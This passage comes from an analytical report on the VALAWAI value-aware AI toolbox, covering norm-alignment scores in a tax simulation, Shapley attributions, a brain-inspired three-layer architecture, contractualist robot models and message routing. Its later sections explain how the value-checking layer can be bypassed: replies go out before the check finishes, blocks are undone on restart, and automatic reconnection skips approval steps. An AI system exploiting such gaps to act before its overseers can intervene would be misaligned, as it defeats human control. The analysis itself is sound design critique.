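The table also shows how far values conflict under given norms. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree *d* under norms *N* if every value in the set has an alignment of at least *d*. The highest degree the values reach is therefore the lowest of their alignments:

*d*ₘₐₓ = min Algn(*N*, *v*), taken over all values *v* in the set

Under the equality norms this gives −0.28, so equality and fairness clash. Under the norms in the last row it gives 0.74.

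The toolbox documentation gives the reverse definition. In VALAWAI's *Value compatibility calculator*, values are compatible to degree *d* if every alignment is at most *d*, and the component computes the highest alignment. By this definition the equality norms make equality and fairness compatible to degree 0.95, although they leave most evaders rich. The definition is also inconsistent, because if every alignment is at most 0.95 it is also at most 0.96, so the highest alignment is the smallest possible *d*, not the largest. This is almost certainly a documentation error. If the code follows it, the calculator reports only how well the norms serve the value they serve best and hides any neglect of the others.

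Even the correct version assumes that a score of 0.74 means the same for every value. Montes and Sierra scaled all their formulas from −1 to 1 to make values easier to compare. But a society scores close to −1 for equality only if one agent owns nearly everything, whereas it scores −1 for fairness whenever no evader is in the poorest fifth. The starting society scored 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness largely because of how the researchers had scaled the formulas. With another scale for fairness, the search for the best compromise would have settled on other norms.

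The compromise is odd because it split the society into one group with more than 50 units of wealth and another with less, and put every evader in the poorer group. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that it is arguably not much of an improvement on the norms found by multiplying the scores.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) uses evolutionary algorithms to optimise for several values at once, for agents who differ in what they value. It tests them on two toy tax scenarios, with two and five values, and finds that the solution depends on the algorithm. A city that used such a method would also have to justify its choice of algorithm.

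### Other ways to choose norms

Norms can also be connected to values without simulation. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), which CORDIS lists among VALAWAI's publications, Marc Serramia and colleagues start from judgements about actions. One function expresses how an action relates to a value, and a second uses this to calculate how far a norm promotes that value. Choosing norms then becomes an optimisation problem, which standard software can solve to find the set with the highest alignment.

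Montes and Sierra criticise earlier work by Serramia's group for taking a norm's support for a value as an input without justifying it. In the village, paying tax looks like an act that promotes equality, so a method that judges actions would favour the tax norm and miss that the tax makes the village less equal when the richest man evades it. However, such a method needs no simulator, and none exists for most real societies. It also suits values that concern conduct rather than results, such as a ban on lying.

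Manel Rodríguez-Soto, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar adjust rewards instead of rules in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023), also on the CORDIS list. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here each agent has one reward for its own goals and another for ethical behaviour, and the designer looks for a weight on the ethical reward that makes ethical behaviour earn the most in total. If an agent gets 10 for grabbing an apple and 4 for leaving it to a hungrier neighbour, and leaving it also earns 1 ethical point, any weight above 6 makes leaving it the better choice. This is harder with several agents, because the best choice for one depends on what the others have learned. The approach suits a designer who controls the rewards the agents learn from. Montes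 and Sierra chose norms because a platform's host often can't control the rewards of agents that other people bring to it.

Norms could also come from the agents themselves. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work for often overlooking that an agent with values acts among others who have their own. They propose agents that reason about the moral implications of norms and then agree on which to adopt. Osman describes a related mechanism in which agents judge a norm by other agents' values as well as their own, using theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

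In the alignment formula, this means repeating the calculation with the other agent's *fᵥ*. The richest villager might think that equality means everybody keeping the same proportion of what they had. By his formula, the village is perfectly equal without a tax, and a tax with equal payouts makes it less equal. An agent that proposes the tax could foresee his objection before the meeting if it has guessed his formula correctly. Osman says only that the mechanism could eventually help agents negotiate over norms. She also mentions separate work on automated negotiation, in which agents weigh fairness and equality alongside their own gains.

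### Simulating policies on poverty

The project's researchers have also used simulation to study the rejection of poor people, which the philosopher Adela Cortina named *aporophobia* in 1995. Some social scientists suspect that laws which discriminate against the poor make poverty harder to reduce. Montes, Curto and colleagues (2023) knew of no study that had unequivocally shown this effect. In *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making*, they proposed to test it with a simulation whose agents act on their needs, with Barcelona as the first case.

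*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Sierra, 2024) simulates the effects of policies that specialised NGOs helped classify as discriminatory or not. In the simulation, discriminatory policies led to greater wealth inequality. Sierra presents this result as a basis for poverty policies that act on discrimination.

The result is weaker than that because the simulation measured inequality, not poverty. If everyone in the village lost half their coins, the Gini index would stay at 0.25 while all four became poorer. The classification may also have partly determined the result, since policies that experts call discriminatory against the poor are likely to include some that keep money from them, and such policies widen the wealth gap in almost any model. The simulation can still help show how large the effect would be and which policies cause most of it, but only if its agents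 react to policies as the people of Barcelona would.

### How the score depends on the simulator, the formula and the horizon

Sampling error is small compared with the errors that come from choices people make before the first simulated run. In the village with part-time inspectors, the average of 500 runs would typically be within about 0.003 of its true value.

The agents in the tax game make no choices. Evaders always try to evade and the others always pay. Under the norms that maximise the product of both values, the second-poorest fifth pays 79% of its wealth in tax every round, and no agent responds by hiding money, moving away or joining the evaders. Montes and Sierra kept the agents simple to focus on the search, and they say the example is not meant to reflect real tax policy. They expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason and on the mix of agents, and they call their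 choice of ten evaders arbitrary.

Montes's released Python package, *ValAlgn*, offers one remedy. Besides the sampling method, it can read norms written in a special language, turn them into a game and use game theory to work out how strategic players would behave under them. An evader would then weigh the fine against the tax. But real people are not perfectly strategic either, so the score would still depend on an assumption about behaviour.

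The results for the prisoner's dilemma and for fairness in the tax game show that the choice of formula matters just as much. Montes and Sierra leave the meaning of each value entirely to the system designer. They hope that a later method will derive formulas from abstract values automatically, which would move the choice from the designer to whoever builds that method.

The length of the simulation, its horizon, can change the verdict even when the simulator and the formula stay the same. Suppose that in the invented village the man with 6 coins evades the tax, not the richest, and that the village levies it every year:

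| Years of tax | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with equality | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In the first year, the tax takes from the richest villager and the village becomes more equal. But the evader gets a share of the fund every year and never pays into it, so after one year he has caught up with the richest, and by the fourth the village is less equal than it was without a tax. A calculation over three years therefore favors the tax, but adding a fourth year reverses the result.

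All the tax game's results are for ten rounds. Scoring only the last round ignores everything before it, so a norm that leads through a famine to a prosperous tenth round scores as well as one that reaches the same prosperity without a famine. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. Sierra and colleagues add that someone might want to give the distant future more weight.

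In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that any match between a group's norms and its members' values is temporary, because members come and go and both norms and values evolve. They want methods that detect misalignment and keep correcting it, but they describe the challenges without offering a tested solution. VALAWAI's calculators would have to repeat the calculation whenever the group, its rules or its formulas change.

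### Do Shapley scores explain anything?

An alignment score does not say which norm deserves the credit. For this the toolbox borrows the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. A player's share is the average amount that she adds when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. VALAWAI's *Shapley calculator* treats the norms as the players and alignment as the winnings. The share of norm *nᵢ* is

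*φᵢ*(*v*) = Σ [ |*N′*|! (|*N*| − |*N′*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ Algn(*N′* ∪ {*nᵢ*}, *v*) − Algn(*N′*, *v*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *N′* of the norms that leaves out *nᵢ*. The second bracket is what the norm adds to that subset, and the first is the proportion of orders in which exactly those norms come before it.

In the village where the richest man evades the tax, the tax and its enforcement can be treated as two norms. The tax alone lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.475. Enforcement alone leaves it at 0.5, because there is no tax to enforce. Together they raise it to 0.625, assuming that enforcement always works.

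| Order | The tax adds | Enforcement adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax first | −0.025 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Enforcement first | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

Enforcement gets the larger share because the tax does harm without it. Montes and Sierra prove that the shares add up to the whole gain for any set of norms.

Their results for the tax game, for each set of norms and the value it was built to serve, are:

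| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Punishment | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The last column divides a gain of 0.88 into parts, but the parts add up to 0.83. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so at least one printed number must be wrong.

In the equality column, collecting taxes gets credit but redistributing them gets almost none, probably because of how the calculator removes a norm. It resets the norm's numbers to a baseline, chosen so that the system stays in its starting state, instead of deleting the norm. For redistribution, the baseline is an equal share for each fifth. The equality norms already pay out fairly equal shares, so resetting them changes little. Montes and Sierra take the column to mean that redistribution does not matter and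 conclude that wealth evens out right after collection, which is probably a misreading.

When all four villagers pay the 25% tax, they are left with 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 coins before the money is shared out, and their Gini index is still 0.25. The whole gain in equality comes from sharing the money equally. But if the village treated collecting and sharing as separate norms, with equal shares as the baseline, sharing would score 0 and collecting would be credited with the whole gain.

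A norm can score 0.00, as collection does in the last column, and still have an effect. Montes and Sierra checked whether adding a norm ever lowers the alignment. For the equality norms it never does, so a zero there would mean that the norm has no effect. For the other two sets it sometimes does, so collection may raise the alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, with the two effects cancelling.

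Baselines are also hard to find outside a toy model. Montes and Sierra set theirs by intuition and have no general method. In a hospital, where an illness progresses whatever the protocol, there may be no setting of the rules under which nothing changes. The number of norm combinations to simulate also grows quickly, from 16 for four norms to over a million for twenty.

Osman plans to build on the project's explicit representation of values to fill the gap in research on value-based explanation. The Shapley scores are a partial start. They relate norms to values numerically, much as the same technique relates a prediction to its inputs elsewhere in explainable AI, and Montes and Sierra offer them to system designers for checking a design before use. People affected by the norms would want a different kind of explanation. A villager who has just had to pay may ask why the inspectors chose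 him, why equality matters more than his savings, or why equality means a low Gini index, and the Shapley scores don't explain any of these.

The calculation shows the real reason for a choice, whereas the reasons that language models give may not be the real ones. In the tax game, the search chose the norms because they scored well on a known formula, so "these norms scored 0.93 for fairness" is the true reason for their selection. But Montes and Sierra had to guess from the tax rates how the norms achieved their scores, and they found the norms for the product of both values the hardest to interpret.

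## The three-layer architecture and the model of moral judgement behind it

The grant text on CORDIS describes two "pillars" for value-aware AI. One is an architecture for consciousness inspired by the Global Neuronal Workspace (GNW), a theory of how the brain makes a piece of information available to all its specialised parts. The other is a framework for moral decision-making based on psychology, social cognition and research on the social brain. The architecture shaped the whole toolbox. The moral framework led to a model of judgement that the project's researchers published and tried out in simulation, but the toolbox documentation lists no component that uses it.

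### From blackboards to the brain

Brain researchers took the idea of a workspace from AI. Blackboard systems, which AI researchers began to develop in the late 1960s, consist of specialist programs that share one store of data. In a system for understanding speech, one program might record the sounds it has recognised, another might use them to propose words, and a third might propose a sentence that fits the words. Each program can be written without knowledge of how the others work. A supervisory program selects which proposal to process next.

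The psychologist Bernard Baars turned this into a theory of the mind in 1988. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for Baars, a perception becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processors can use it. A driver deep in conversation may stop at a red light and a minute later be unable to say whether she stopped. On Baars's account, her visual and motor systems dealt with the light by themselves while the conversation occupied the workspace.

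The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, who co-wrote the review, proposed in 1998 that the brain might do the broadcasting through neurons with long fibres. These neurons link distant regions, collect information from the processors and send it back down to them. Contents compete to enter this network. In "ignition", a subset of the neurons that codes for one content becomes active all at once while the other workspace neurons are suppressed, so a content either takes over the workspace or fails to enter it.

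Mashour and colleagues cite many experiments in support. When people see a faint image on some trials and miss it on others, the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be the same. After 200 to 300 milliseconds the activity suddenly diverges, and on the trials where people see the image it spreads towards the front and top of the brain. But researchers dispute which part of this activity marks awareness, and Mashour and colleagues call the controversy unresolved. Dehaene and Changeux had proposed one late brain wave as the most consistent sign of awareness, but it disappears when people report seeing something irrelevant to their task. The wave may therefore reflect what people do with a perception after they have it.

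### What VALAWAI kept and what it added

VALAWAI's *Neural Models* applies the theory to software in two layers. The bottom layer, C0, contains modules that each do one job, such as recognising faces or detecting emotions. They run in parallel, and their inner workings are hidden from one another. The layer above, C1, is the workspace, where the modules' outputs compete until the system settles on one coherent account of the situation and of what to do. VALAWAI assumes a winner-takes-all competition but leaves open how to run it. Developers could use a shared store of data with a central supervisor, as in a blackboard system, or let the components organise themselves.

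VALAWAI adds a third layer, C2, which monitors the activity in C1, deliberates about it and feeds the outcome back into C1. This turns the GNW into the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW). VALAWAI compares the RGNW to an earlier cognitive architecture for robot consciousness that already had a reflective layer, but C2's reflection on values is new.

C1 and C2 have different meanings in neuroscience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) uses C1 for global availability, the capacity to select a piece of information and use it flexibly, and C2 for self-monitoring, which includes noticing one's own errors and knowing what one does not know. VALAWAI turned these capacities of a single mind into layers of separate programs and narrowed C2 to reflection on values. A C2 component that scores tax rules for equality monitors the rules, but it is not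 required to notice its own mistakes, such as the reversed formula for give and take in the uHelp example.

VALAWAI also places values differently than Baars did. According to Mashour and colleagues, Baars counted value systems among the processors connected to the workspace, along with memory and plans for movement. A value judgement would then compete with other contents for attention, and could lose. Giving values their own layer keeps VALAWAI from ignoring fairness whenever something else competes more strongly. But a layer outside the competition needs another way to affect the decision, and its influence depends on the rules for feedback and control.

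VALAWAI justifies the extra layer by appealing to psychology. People judge moral questions partly by quick intuition, which VALAWAI likens to C0 and C1, and partly by slow reasoning, which it likens to C2. It cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for this division and says that brain imaging by Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2001 confirmed it. Greene's team found that dilemmas about harming somebody at close quarters engaged brain areas linked to emotion more than other dilemmas did, which is compatible with two kinds of processing but does not confirm them.

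Haidt's model is also an awkward basis for the architecture because he argues that intuition usually comes first and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend a judgement they have already made. A C2 layer built on that model would defend C1's judgements. VALAWAI needs C2 to revise them through reflection, which Haidt thinks people seldom do. That is a reasonable goal for a machine, but it means C2 has to improve on human moral psychology rather than copy it.

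### Who may control whom

In its rules for the architecture, VALAWAI separates data flow, in which components exchange information, from control flow, in which one component changes how something else behaves. Data may flow between any two components, in the same layer or in different ones. Control runs only downwards:

| Layer | Task | What sets its behaviour | What it may control |
|---|---|---|---|
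| C0 | Senses the world and acts on it | Adjustable parameters | The outside world |
| C1 | Combines information and decides | Norms | C0 components |
| C2 | Reflects on values | Values | C1 and C0 components, and the connections between them |

A component needs a representation of anything it controls. To retune a detector, a C1 component needs information about which parameters the detector has, which the detector may have to supply. To rewire the system, a C2 component needs the topology, a map of which components send messages to which others.

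Because norms set the behaviour of C1, a C2 component could in principle use the toolbox's calculators to compare several sets of norms and write the one with the highest alignment into C1. A mistake in the simulator or the formula would then change what the system does without anyone reading the score first.

C1 and C2 can affect the outside world only through C0. For example, the toolbox's email programs in VALAWAI's *C0* include a sensor that retrieves messages from an account and an actuator that sends them. According to VALAWAI's *C1*, the program that writes the replies belongs to C1, and it cannot send anything itself. The rule follows the analogy with the brain, where decisions reach the world through the motor system. It also lets a developer record or block actions at the actuators, since every effect on the world passes through one.

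However, the rule does not make the actuator wait for C2. A C1 component may order an action while C2 is still deliberating, so C2 may reflect on an action only after it has happened. C2 can prevent an action by cutting the connection between C1 and the actuator, but only if it does so in time. Developers who want C2 to approve each action beforehand must build that step themselves.

VALAWAI currently assumes that components in the same layer do not control one another and can coordinate by exchanging data. This leaves disagreements within C2 unsettled. The toolbox has separate C2 components that score a medical treatment for autonomy, beneficence, justice and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). If similar components could rewire a system, one might open a connection that another would close, and the rules do not determine which would prevail. A winner-takes-all competition would resolve the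 conflict, but VALAWAI describes one only for the workspace, and it treats the choice between central and distributed coordination as an implementation detail for later.

People steer C2 by choosing its values, and no component controls it. VALAWAI assumes for now that people set these values by hand while the system is offline. This leaves decisions about value systems to humans, as the project promised, and protects C2 from users who might try to shift its values by flooding it with feedback. It also delays changes that users want. The single mothers who used uHelp changed their idea of fairness after seeing how the app treated volunteers, and a C2 component would have kept applying their old idea until somebody stopped the system and changed the setting. VALAWAI mentions direct influence by users as possible future work.

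### Switching the hate-speech detector

VALAWAI illustrates rewiring with hate speech. A C2 component might disconnect a C1 component from one hate-speech detector and connect it to another that takes users' feedback into account. The documentation describes only the switch, so the forum and its members here are invented to show how it could work:

1. The members of a forum use an old insult as a friendly name for themselves. A C0 component collects a new post containing the word, and detector A, also in C0, labels the post as hate speech.
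2. A C1 component applies the forum's norm that three hateful posts lead to a suspension. This is the author's third, so C1 instructs a C0 actuator to suspend her.
3. A C2 component receives data from the detector and from C1. It compares the suspensions with the forum's values, which include protecting members from abuse, and finds that most of the suspended people had abused nobody.
4. The C2 component looks up the connections, finds detector B, which members have been correcting, and connects C1 to B instead of A.
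5. When the next such post arrives, B lets it pass. The norm has not changed, but it now applies to different posts.

C2 could instead have adjusted detector A, raised the norm's limit from three posts to five, or just reported to C1 that the suspensions served the forum's values badly and left C1 to respond. VALAWAI also describes a C1 component that refines a detector by updating its adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a trained model. A 2023 paper by Thiago Freitas dos Santos and colleagues, one of the publications on CORDIS, covers learning such adapters across communities to follow how the meaning of a norm violation evolves.

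Anyone can inspect and reverse a rewiring, because the map shows that C1 used to take its input from A and now takes it from B, whereas a change to thousands of adapter parameters is hard to read. But a switch works only if a better detector already exists and C2 can identify it as better. In step 3, C2 had to establish that the suspended members had abused nobody, which is the question that detector A got wrong. If C2 relies on a language model to answer it, the new judgement is also unexplained. If it relies on complaints from suspended members, it needs a way to identify the justified ones.

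The toolbox does not yet demonstrate any of this. VALAWAI's *C2* lists nine components that measure alignment, compute values for medical treatments, identify moral content in posts about immigration, or write reflections on a dialogue, but it describes none of them as changing another component or the topology. Their results can influence C1 as feedback, which VALAWAI calls the indirect route. The direct route, in which C2 retunes or rewires the rest, is part of the design. Any rewiring would have to go through the Master Of VALAWAI (MOV), the toolbox's central program, which routes the messages.

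### How much depends on the neuroscience

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* the most demanding test of the GNW theory so far. Supporters of the theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and the experiments tested the predictions against each other. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity with three methods.

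Both theories did badly on important points. Supporters of the GNW had predicted that the workspace would ignite when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, since the content of consciousness changes both times. The researchers found little sign of the second ignition. The prefrontal cortex, which is central to the theory, also carried only some of the information about what people were seeing. Nor did the results support integrated information theory's claim that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as a person sees something.

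These results matter very little for VALAWAI's software. Its rules contain no counterpart to ignition, so the architecture does not depend on whether a second ignition occurs. C2 could still switch the hate-speech detector even if researchers abandoned the theory. Engineers have other reasons for putting a supervisor above a decision-maker and the decision-maker above sensors and actuators, and people can judge VALAWAI's version by whether it keeps behaviour in line with values.

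The neuroscience has to support the grant text's larger claim that the toolbox rests on a scientifically grounded architecture for consciousness. That claim would be weak even if the theory were right, because VALAWAI kept the outline of the workspace and left most of its mechanism unspecified. According to the theory, whatever wins the competition in the brain goes out to every processor, whereas a VALAWAI component receives only the messages that its connections carry. If the forum had a component for detecting irony but nobody had connected it, that component could not help with the disputed posts. C2 can partly make up for this by adding connections, provided that it can identify which component would be useful.

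Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that a workspace can also arise without anyone designing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they describe a small set of internal representations that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to put into words and also used for reasoning in several steps. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited and published, Dehaene and Naccache accept this as global availability and see preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They add that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated, and that the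 model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that sustains the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the full architecture either. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on a model whose parameters anyone can download. If the claim holds up, it complicates VALAWAI's picture, because several of the project's components are language models, and each could contain a workspace that C2 cannot reach by rewiring the connections between components.

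### Judging an act by whether it can be justified

The moral framework builds on contractualism. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, define it as the theory that an act is permissible if everyone relevantly affected by it could reasonably agree to it. Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral agents as relational systems*, apply contractualism to machines. They object to utilitarian algorithms, which maximise benefit and minimise harm, because these ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. In their contract-based model, an artificial system is party to a social contract and has obligations to the people it deals with.

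The model evaluates an action by the norms it breaks and estimates how relevant those norms are to each person affected. It also learns from people's feedback, which can produce new norms or change how much a norm matters in a particular group or kind of relationship. For example, waking somebody may be a minor matter between brothers but a serious one between a care robot and a patient.

Suppose a cleaning robot serves four housemates. Nora is asleep after a night shift, and the other three have asked the robot to vacuum the living room now. Compared with waiting until the evening, vacuuming now would benefit each of the three by 3 on an invented scale and harm Nora by 6, because it would wake her. It would also break the norm against waking people, which Nora gives a relevance of 0.9. Waiting would break the norm that the robot does chores when asked, which each of the others gives a relevance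 of 0.4.

| Way of deciding | Vacuum now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | +3 | 0 | Vacuum now |
| Compare the strongest single objection | 0.9 | 0.4 | Wait |
| Add up everybody's objections | 0.9 | 1.2 | Vacuum now |

If the robot adds up gains and losses, it sacrifices Nora's sleep to three small conveniences. If it looks for the option that it can best justify to each person, it waits, because nobody's reason for wanting the room clean now is as strong as Nora's reason for wanting to sleep. But the last row shows that estimating the relevance of norms is not enough to get this result, because the majority wins again if the model adds the objections up. The parameter *p* controlled the same choice, between adding objections up and comparing them individually, in the method for combining value systems.

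Contractualists in the tradition of the philosopher Thomas Scanlon compare objections one person at a time, as in the middle row. But if a hundred people each had an objection of 0.85, Nora's 0.9 would still outweigh them all, and many people find that as hard to accept as sacrificing Nora.

Vidal and colleagues also oversimplify utilitarianism when they write that it neglects how burdens are distributed as long as the majority benefits. A utilitarian adds up the size of the gains and losses rather than counting how many people benefit. If Nora lost 10 instead of 6 by waking up, the sum would be −1 and a utilitarian robot would wait too. But a utilitarian can't give Nora a claim that holds however much the others gain.

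People seem to reason in a contractualist way some of the time, and Levine and colleagues present evidence of this in moral judgement. Le Pargneux (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments in which 2,764 participants made decisions with real money in a game designed to distinguish contractualism from rival theories. Their decisions and moral judgements fitted contractualism and were hard to explain by consequences or fixed rules alone. These findings cannot establish that a machine ought to judge as people do, but they are useful to VALAWAI, which aims for systems whose reasons people will accept.

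The contract-based model does not fit easily with the alignment formula. Abbo and Belpaeme, who work on the project's robots at Ghent University, say in *Values in Social Robots* that VALAWAI's definition of values as preferences over states of the world agrees with contractualism. But the formula counts only a norm's consequences. In the tax game, the norms chosen for fairness kept the evaders in the poorest fifth, along with any honest agents there. An honest agent in that group would have good grounds to reject those norms, but the formula does not account for this objection unless the definition of fairness includes it.

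### A cleaning robot called Sweepy

Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus turned the idea into a program. They described it first in a 2024 preprint and then in *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (2025). The program controls a simulated cleaning robot called Sweepy, which decides by combining predefined norms with feedback from its users. They report that in extensive simulations Sweepy learned from the feedback and adapted its actions in different scenarios. They conclude that the contractualist approach supports users' autonomy and fairness better than utilitarian or deontological (rule-based) models.

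The simulations are evidence that the program can adapt, but they are weaker evidence for the comparison with other moral theories, because a robot doesn't have to be contractualist to adapt to a user's preferences. A utilitarian robot could also learn from Nora's complaints how much she minds the noise, and would then give her loss a larger number. The theories give different answers when several people make conflicting demands. The simulated users also react as the researchers programmed them to, so their higher satisfaction doesn't establish that real housemates would be satisfied.

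Learning from feedback also blurs a distinction that contractualists care about, between what a person wants and what she could reasonably object to. If one housemate gives Sweepy a bad rating whenever it waits for Nora to wake up, the robot learns that he cares a lot about prompt cleaning, but it can't tell from ratings alone whether his objection is reasonable. Predefined norms can stop the robot from giving in to him, but then the designer who wrote them has decided what is reasonable. Dalmasso and colleagues define an appropriate act as one that can be justified by the norms governing interactions between pairs of agents. Sweepy has a separate relationship with each of the four housemates, and an act it can justify to one may wrong another.

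*Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?* compared people's reactions to robots and humans who followed utilitarian, deontological or contractualist principles. Participants rated contractualist agents as more reliable, more morally trustworthy and more like moral agents than utilitarian ones, and as more reliable than deontological ones. These ratings measure impressions, not the quality of a robot's moral reasoning. If that reasoning is worse than it appears, a design that makes a robot seem more like a moral agent could add to the false impressions of AI that the consortium warns about.

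It is unclear whether the toolbox includes the model. The periodic report on CORDIS, which runs to March 2025, lists it among six main results that the consortium foresaw. CORDIS also lists a white paper called *Integrative Model of Moral Cognition for AI* and two releases under the title *RGNW Toolbox and Moral Cognition Tools*, so the consortium did intend to ship moral cognition tools with the toolbox, and these may include Sweepy's code. But none of the four C1 and nine C2 components in the documentation is contract-based. The closest is a C2 component that uses a language model to write reflections on a dialogue in light of a list of values, and its description doesn't mention the people affected by an action or the norms it breaks.

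Adding the contract-based model would also conflict with VALAWAI's rule that people set the values of C2 by hand, offline, because the model changes the weight of its norms as people respond to it. The model would fit more easily in C1, where norms already set the behaviour and C2 may change them. But Nora's complaint would then change how the robot decides, while C2, the layer meant to reflect on values, would still use the old settings.

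## The toolbox and how its components connect

The VALAWAI toolbox consists of twenty documented components and the Master Of VALAWAI (MOV), a central program that connects them and passes messages between them. Each component runs as a separate program in its own container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. Developers choose the components they want and write any that are missing.

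### Installing the MOV

According to VALAWAI's *Deployment*, developers need only Docker, a program for running containers. They copy the MOV's code from GitHub and run one script, which builds the MOV and starts two helper programs. RabbitMQ, a message broker, holds messages in queues until another program collects them. MongoDB, a database, stores the list of components, the connections between them and the log. The default password for both is "password", which VALAWAI marks as critical to change.

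The MOV also offers a web page for managing the system. VALAWAI's *Web user interface* describes separate views for components, connections and log messages. Users can add or remove components and enable, disable or delete any connection. They can therefore change connections by hand in the same ways a C2 component can.

### How a component joins

Every component comes with a file that lists its channels (the named queues where it sends or receives messages) and the format of the messages on each one. The file uses AsyncAPI, a standard notation for services that communicate through messages. VALAWAI's *Component Specification* also sets the format of channel names. For example, the e-mail replier receives e-mails on `valawai/c1/llm_email_replier/data/received_e_mail`, where the parts after `valawai` identify the layer, the component, the kind of traffic (data or control) and the operation.

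When a component starts, it goes through the steps in VALAWAI's *Register Component*:

1. The component sends the MOV its type (C0, C1 or C2), name, version and the full text of its AsyncAPI file.
2. The MOV checks that this information is valid and stores it.
3. The MOV compares the messages that the new component publishes with those that the registered components accept, and the reverse. Wherever the formats match, it creates a connection.
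4. If the component has a channel for it, the MOV sends a confirmation with an identifier, which the component needs later to unregister.

According to VALAWAI, the MOV automatically enables new connections between components of different types. A connection within one layer apparently stays off until someone enables it.

From then on, the MOV listens to the first component's channel and copies each message to the second component's channel, so neither component needs information about the other. A developer could replace the e-mail sensor with one that reads a contact form, and the replier would work unchanged as long as the message format stayed the same.

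The MOV creates every connection that the formats allow, which causes problems when two components do the same job. In the hate-speech example, the C1 component was meant to use detector A until a C2 component switched it to detector B. If both detectors publish their labels in the same format, the MOV will connect both to C1 when they register. A post that both label as hateful could then count twice towards the limit of three. Somebody would have to disable B's connection first, so that C1 used only A until C2 made the switch.

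C2 components can also observe traffic between other components. If a C2 component has a channel for this, the MOV looks for connections whose messages the component can read and sends it a copy of each message. According to VALAWAI's *Notify about a sent message through a topology connection*, the copy comes with the sender, the receiver, the time and the connection's identifier.

### Following one e-mail

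VALAWAI publishes a small demonstration that answers e-mails. Besides the e-mail sensor, replier and actuator, VALAWAI names a fourth component for it, a C2 analyser that checks whether an answer agrees with certain values. The sample messages in VALAWAI's *LLM e-mail replier* come from a correspondence with a Jane Doe, who asks how to create a VALAWAI component. With all four components running, her e-mail would take this route:

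1. The sensor checks the mailbox at regular intervals, finds Jane's e-mail and publishes it as a message with the sender, subject, text and time of arrival.
2. The MOV copies the message to the replier.
3. The replier passes it to zephyr-7b-beta, a small open language model from 2023, with the instruction to be a polite chatbot that always tries to solve customers' problems. It publishes the model's answer, which in the sample points Jane to the documentation.
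4. The MOV copies the answer to the actuator, and sends another copy to the analyser.
5. The actuator sends the answer to the mail server while the analyser is still checking it.

As published, the demonstration answers e-mails automatically without checking any values. Its configuration file starts seven containers: the sensor, the replier, the actuator, the MOV, RabbitMQ, MongoDB and a test mail server. It does not start an analyser, and the documentation's list of C2 components does not include one.

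### Whether the check can stop a reply

Even with an analyser, the check can only assess a reply, not block it. VALAWAI's *Services* states that the actuator converts any message on its channel into an e-mail, and the documentation describes no step in which the MOV waits for the result of the check. VALAWAI's summary of the demonstration also places the check after the reply is sent.

The analyser's copy of the message includes the identifier of the connection between the replier and the actuator, so the analyser could tell the MOV to disable that connection. This would almost certainly come too late to stop Jane's reply and would block only the next one.

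The block might not last either. When a component shuts down, the MOV removes all its connections. When the component restarts, the MOV recreates every matching connection and enables those between layers, so restarting the replier would undo the analyser's decision. The blocked replies could also go out later. RabbitMQ normally keeps unread messages in their queue, so if somebody enabled the connection again, the MOV might collect them and pass them to the actuator.

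The analyser would also lack context, because a reply contains its recipients, subject and text but no reference to the e-mail it answers. "Yes, you can take both together" is harmless if the customer asked about two discount codes, but possibly dangerous if she asked about two medicines. The analyser would need a second channel for incoming e-mails and would have to match them to the replies by address and subject line.

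A developer who wants replies approved before they are sent could put a new component between the replier and the actuator. But if it received and published ordinary replies, the MOV would still connect the replier directly to the actuator, which would also send the unapproved version of each reply. One solution is to give approved replies their own format, for example with an extra field for the approval, and to change the actuator to accept only that format. The MOV would then no longer match the replier with the actuator.

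### The twenty components

The documentation lists seven components in C0, four in C1 and nine in C2. The last column shows which of the project's three use cases a component serves, or "general" if it isn't tied to any of them.

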